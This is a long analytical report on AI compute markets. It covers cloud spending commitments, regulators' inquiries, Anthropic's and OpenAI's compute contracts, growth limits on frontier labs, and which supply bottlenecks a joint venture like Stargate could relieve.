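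This changes what an AI model really costs. The extra cost to the customer is

extra cost = price of the model − part of the commitment that would otherwise go to waste

A hypothetical retailer has promised to spend $30 million with Amazon over three years and is on course to spend $28 million. Buying $2 million of Anthropic's models through AWS would cost it nothing extra, because it would owe Amazon that money anyway. The same amount of OpenAI's models through Azure would cost it another $2 million, so OpenAI's models would have to be much better to win that customer.

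A retailer that would have spent the full $30 million without any AI does not get this advantage, because it would pay extra for the AI. It would still have the convenience of one bill, one set of security checks, and models that run near its data.

These commitments helped Microsoft while Azure was the only big cloud that could sell OpenAI's main models. Companies that had committed money to Azure could spend it on the best-known models. Companies committed to Amazon or Google had to pay OpenAI directly or open an Azure account, and that account could lead to further business for Microsoft. This helps explain why Microsoft considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over their agreement in early 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*.

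The April 2026 agreement ended the restriction. OpenAI's models then became available on Amazon's cloud, and on Google Cloud in October. The retailer in the example can now spend its leftover $2 million on either developer's models without leaving AWS. OpenAI gains access to budgets it could not reach before, and customers have one less reason to leave Amazon and Google. Microsoft still collects its share of OpenAI's revenue, up to the cap, but it loses the chance to sell anything else to customers who buy the models through Amazon or Google.

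Microsoft's results show no damage so far. Azure grew by 43% in the quarter to June and 48% in the next. But this is weak evidence that exclusivity didn't matter. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes all three clouds as short of capacity in the third quarter, and a company with a queue of customers can lose some of them without losing revenue. The loss would show up only when Microsoft has spare capacity. Google's sales of OpenAI's models began after the quarter ended, so the figures don't reflect them.

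### What regulators found

Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have all looked at these markets, but their inquiries cover different things.

The FTC staff report of January 2025 deals most directly with AI. The staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained shares of the developers' revenue, some rights to be consulted or to limit what the developers did, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other companies to get computing and skilled engineers. The report did not find that anyone had broken the law, and it required no changes. Microsoft and OpenAI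 have since dropped several of the exclusive terms for their own reasons.

Britain's CMA published its decision on the cloud market as a whole in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK customers' spending and that few customers ever switched. It blamed the fees that clouds charge for moving data out, technical differences between the clouds, and Microsoft's practice of charging more for some of its software when it runs on a rival's cloud. The decision imposed no rules itself, but the inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", a legal label that would allow it to set rules for each.

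The CMA also examined committed spending agreements and did not find that they harmed competition as they then worked. That conclusion applies better to a market where clouds offer similar products than to one where only one cloud has a product that customers badly want, as Azure did with OpenAI's models until 2026.

In November 2025, the European Commission opened three inquiries under the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts special duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses can hardly avoid. Two are about whether AWS and Azure are gatekeepers even though they don't meet the law's usual size tests, and the Commission aimed to finish them in about twelve months. The third is about whether the law's rules suit cloud computing, with a report due after about eighteen months, in spring 2027.

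The British and European inquiries are mostly about customers who are already on a cloud and find it hard to leave. Their remedies would do little for a start-up that cannot get chips in the first place.

### Smaller buyers and new suppliers

The complaint on behalf of smaller buyers is that OpenAI and Anthropic sign for whole data centres years in advance, leaving the remaining capacity scarce and expensive. AWS had already sold its capacity for all of 2026 and most of 2027. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in July that the shortage was visible in spot-market prices for computing, which customers without long contracts pay. Universities and small companies usually can't sign five-year contracts, so they are more exposed to those prices.

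The leading cloud providers' combined market share slipped in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and several newcomers arrived. SpaceX held 3% of the market that quarter, CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each, and OpenAI about 1%. CoreWeave's cloud revenue had grown from almost nothing to $1.5 billion a quarter in the two years to the end of 2025, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. If long contracts were closing the market, one would instead expect the same few suppliers to hold more of it each year. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*, published in late 2025, took roughly that view, arguing that the leaders' growth made it even harder for smaller providers to gain a foothold.

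Long-term contracts helped neoclouds such as CoreWeave enter the market, because these companies could borrow against the contracts. Some of the capacity that AI labs are accused of hoarding would not exist without the labs' orders.

The new suppliers sell largely to the same few customers, so their arrival does not necessarily mean more supply for small buyers. SpaceX's 3% share comes to about $5 billion a quarter. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so it provided about three-quarters of that amount if it paid the full rate all summer. TensorWave's new capacity is for OpenAI alone. The market shares may also include some computing twice, once when SpaceX rents it to Anthropic and again when Anthropic sells businesses access to its models.

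John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. The newcomers compete with AWS, which made $17.8 billion of operating profit in the quarter, and with Google Cloud, which made $11.1 billion. If the weaker newcomers fail or sell themselves to a hyperscaler, the leaders' share could start rising again.

Most small businesses, however, pay to use a model rather than rent AI chips. The market has become more open for them because they can now buy OpenAI's models from three large clouds. Buyers who need the chips themselves, such as academic researchers and new developers who want to train their own models, have the strongest complaint. Market shares don't show whether long contracts have shut these buyers out. Finding out would require figures on how long small customers wait for chips and what they pay compared with the labs,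 which the cloud companies don't publish.

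## Whether computing supply limits the leading AI developers

The case for building on Stargate's scale assumes that frontier labs can't get enough compute. According to this argument, more compute lets a lab train better models and serve more users, but demand for it is growing faster than companies can supply it. A lab that secures capacity early would therefore pull ahead, because its competitors would have to wait or pay more.

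### What a lab gains from more compute

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its capacity for several years in a row. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Its computing power grew faster because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million, or 17-fold, in two years. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve around a billion users.

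Every answer a model gives uses compute, so a lab needs more of it to serve more people. It is harder to show that more compute makes better models, because a lab that adds chips usually also hires researchers and improves its methods. In October 2026 Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Because DeepMind named the two causes together, its explanation doesn't show how much the compute contributed.

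Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but its Argon model didn't take the lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. That was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. However, DeepMind may have had no more compute than OpenAI, because Google uses many of its chips for other things.

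### Signs of a shortage

Rental prices are the clearest sign that demand has outgrown supply. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, according to Epoch AI. Prices for existing chips would normally fall as better ones arrive, and the world's stock of AI compute had just tripled in a year. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic most likely caused the increase. Labs willing to pay the higher price could still get chips.

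Anthropic paid more for some of its computing capacity in 2026 because it bought late. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that the company was surprised by demand for Claude Code and Cowork, its products for programmers and office workers. Its revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That quarter it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it told investors "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

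*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. If short-term compute costs an illustrative 30% more than compute contracted earlier, Anthropic would have saved about $1.15 billion by signing earlier, about twice its operating loss.

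Some of this shortage resulted from deliberate caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will generate. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. Anthropic therefore plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If the forecasts are sound, growth will exceed that scenario about nine times in ten, so the company should expect to run short of capacity.

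A rough calculation shows how cautious that is. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute. If all its compute served customers and it had no other costs, it would give up $1.08 of profit for each dollar of compute it lacked and lose $1 for each dollar it didn't need. A company that cared only about its average profit would keep buying until

chance that demand falls below capacity = 1.08 ÷ (1.08 + 1) ≈ 52%

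If a surplus and a shortage of computing capacity were equally harmful to Anthropic, it would plan for roughly the middle of its forecasts. It plans for much less because a shortage loses it sales, while a large surplus could bankrupt it. A lab with a rich backer could afford to order more, so the apparent chip shortage is partly due to labs lacking the money to take that risk.

### Anthropic's contracts

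Anthropic got its compute without a joint venture like Stargate. It published its prospectus for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the company's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The SpaceX figure comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026) gives the Broadcom leases, and its figure for the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda comes from an earlier draft.

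| Supplier | Commitment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases of Google's TPU systems |
| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033; Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029; either side can give 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036; Anthropic can cancel only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to put right |
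| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | $34.9 billion of Lambda's part ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033; Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

Google is also to supply more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion.

In October, Anthropic's commitments were at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion including chip leases, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The total in the 10 November amendment was $900.9 billion, mostly for compute. OpenAI's purchase commitments were about $665 billion in March. The two companies' figures cover different dates and kinds of contract, but Anthropic has clearly been able to contract for compute on a similar scale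 to OpenAI.

About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of it in the year from October 2026, just over four times its third-quarter revenue. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can pay for now. Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its compute even if it goes unused. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion, or about 70%, of its seven largest arrangements.

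The SpaceX contracts are quicker to start and easier to end. Anthropic has expanded its May deal from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion a month and expects to have all the capacity in December 2026, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). In November Musk, the seller, said that Anthropic might seek another 10 gigawatts, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). Anthropic has signed no contract for this additional capacity, which would be about seven times the 1.4 gigawatts it is thought to have had at the end of 2025.

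SpaceX also develops its own models, so Anthropic relies on a competitor that can take the capacity back. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that either company could end one of the two agreements by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Musk had written on X that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's." The arrangement gives Anthropic quick access to the chips but little control over how long it keeps them.

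Anthropic's compute spending fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought expensive short-term capacity. These results make Anthropic's promises more believable to lenders than OpenAI's were in 2025, when OpenAI tried to borrow for its own data centres.

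Like OpenAI, Anthropic leaves most data-centre construction to other companies. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 with the leases it had signed but not yet begun. Under a newer programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips in them. Anthropic expects this arrangement to be cheaper in the long run and to reduce its dependence on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also compete with it.

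The comparison suggests that a frontier lab can secure hundreds of billions of dollars of compute without a joint venture. But it needs suppliers that believe it will pay, and Anthropic had a much stronger business in 2026 than OpenAI had in January 2025. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute also shows the value of ordering early. OpenAI ordered early through its contracts with Oracle and other suppliers, while the joint venture delivered nothing.

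### How long the labs can outgrow the market

One objection to the whole argument is that plenty of compute exists outside the frontier labs. The five leading labs used less than half of the compute running at the end of 2025. If OpenAI or Anthropic needs more, it can outbid those using the rest, such as smaller developers and companies running advertising systems.

SpaceX's decision to rent out its Memphis data centres supports this objection, because Anthropic gained a large amount of compute without anyone building a new site. But other owners won't give up all their chips so easily. Meta, for example, needs chips to run the systems that choose posts and advertisements, which bring in its revenue. Other chips are already committed under long contracts. Labs can also use up the remaining compute quickly if they keep growing faster than the total supply.

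Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs that together hold 20% of the world's compute, the top of its estimated range of 15% to 20% for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. The labs' compute grows fourfold each year and the world's grows threefold, so their share after t years is

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The labs' share of the world's computing capacity would reach 40% after about 2.4 years and 84% after five. It would pass 100% during the sixth year, which is impossible, so before then the labs would have to grow more slowly or the world would have to build capacity faster.

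Five labs together would reach the limit sooner. They had about 38% of the compute in use at the end of 2025, assuming 16 million H100-equivalents were running. If each lab's compute grew fourfold a year, they would need the world's entire supply after about 3.3 years.

The labs' plans suggest slower growth than this. Parekh reports that Anthropic expects to have 5 gigawatts of power capacity in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028, so its capacity would less than double in 2027. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025. Newer chips would add to both companies' computing power, but under these plans their share of the world's compute would rise much more slowly than in the example, and Anthropic's might fall in 2027.

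If the labs reached the limit, faster growth would become extremely expensive. Epoch AI puts investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. To keep quadrupling the compute they add each year, companies would have to multiply their spending by 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1, every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, they would spend about $9.5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

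If computing capacity grew more slowly, AI progress would continue, because chips would still improve and companies could keep adding to their stock of them without raising their budgets. But a lab that wanted to grow much faster than the market would have to take capacity from someone else, and contracts signed early would matter more than they do now.

### Better algorithms

Another objection is that research ideas matter more than chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable models then available.

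A run of that size takes up little of a large lab's compute. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At a third of their peak speed, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (1.19 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓) ≈ 127,000 seconds

or about a day and a half. In practice Anthropic couldn't use all its chips for one run, because they are of different kinds and in different places. But the calculation shows that a lab doesn't need a million chips just to train one such model. It needs most of them for experiments and for its customers.

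*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a lab could match this year's result next year with a sixth of the compute. A lab with a quarter of its rival's compute would therefore need about nine months (log 4 ÷ log 6 ≈ 0.77 years) to match the rival's current results without adding compute. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, a gap that would take about two and a half months to make up in the same way.

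These figures make catching up look easier than it is, because competitors' algorithms improve too. Researchers change jobs and publish some of their ideas, so several labs may soon use similar methods, and the lab with more compute would still have the advantage. More efficient models also cost less to run, which may attract so many new users that a lab needs more chips in total.

Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Researchers have to test their ideas, and they can't tell which ones work without running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

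progress in algorithms ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45

If AI tools make researchers four times as productive but their compute stays the same, their progress speeds up by a factor of only 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1. To progress four times as fast, they also need four times as much compute.

Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to increase its research compute at the same time, and that this brings AI's share below 50%. The exact split is very uncertain because the exponents are assumptions and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but the basic point about experiments doesn't depend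 on the split.

Kaplan seems to agree, since he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab can be short of compute even if better algorithms account for most of its progress, because it may have more promising ideas than it can test.

### Which bottlenecks a joint venture can relieve

Even if frontier labs are short of compute, a joint venture helps only if it can address whatever is limiting supply. A lack of chips, power, sites, local consent or money can limit supply, and a company like Stargate, announced in January 2025, could help with some of these much more than others.

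Of the limits on computing supply, Stargate could do least about chips. A venture can place large orders early, and Stargate's partners had hoped to work with Nvidia from the start. But Nvidia and most of its competitors depend on TSMC's factories, and when those are full, a larger order from one buyer leaves fewer chips for others. Large orders might persuade manufacturers to expand, but a lab can place them through an ordinary contract, without a joint venture. Even the biggest buyers have to wait for chips. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was late.

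A venture can do more to secure electricity if one of its owners is an energy developer. Many data centre developers no longer rely on the public grid alone. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts plans for 177 gigawatts of gas-fired generation dedicated to data centres, which is enough to supply 65% of US homes and more than ninety times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Many of these plants may never open, but the plans suggest that developers are worried about how soon the grid can supply them. SoftBank's SB Energy can combine a power project with a data centre, as it intends to do in Ohio. It could do the same as OpenAI's landlord, without Stargate.

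Land is plentiful in the United States, but a site also needs a power connection, permits and enough space for a large campus. SoftBank had suitable projects and OpenAI needed them. A joint venture could have brought the two together, but their dispute over ownership prevented it.

Local opposition is a growing problem for all developers. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction. They sided against the data centres in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about their utility bills, water use and air pollution.

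These votes covered a small part of the country, and a developer that loses in one town can try another, though moving takes time and the new town may object too. A joint venture can offer to pay for power lines or water systems, but it has no vote in local decisions, and a famous name may attract opposition as easily as support. If new sites become harder to get, those that already have permits will become more valuable. Companies that secured them early, including Oracle in Shackelford County, Texas, would have an advantage that later buyers couldn't easily match.

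A joint venture could help most directly with financing, because strong shareholders can provide capital and guarantee loans. Financing problems already threaten some of Anthropic's future supply. About $213.8 billion of its commitments, almost a quarter of the total in early November, are for arrangements that a party can still end or that depend on conditions such as the supplier obtaining financing, buildings or regulatory approval. Nearly all of that money is due after September 2027. In October Musk wrote that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk competes with many of those companies, but Anthropic also warned its investors that suppliers' financing problems could delay or reduce its capacity.

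The Stargate partners' promise to deploy $100 billion immediately offered a solution to this problem. But the venture never financed the large sites, and OpenAI relied on Oracle's credit and Nvidia's guarantee instead. Anthropic has lined up as much as $42 billion in potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, according to Forlini. Suppliers with strong balance sheets can therefore do much of what a joint venture would do, although they may expect the lab to use their chips or cloud services in return.
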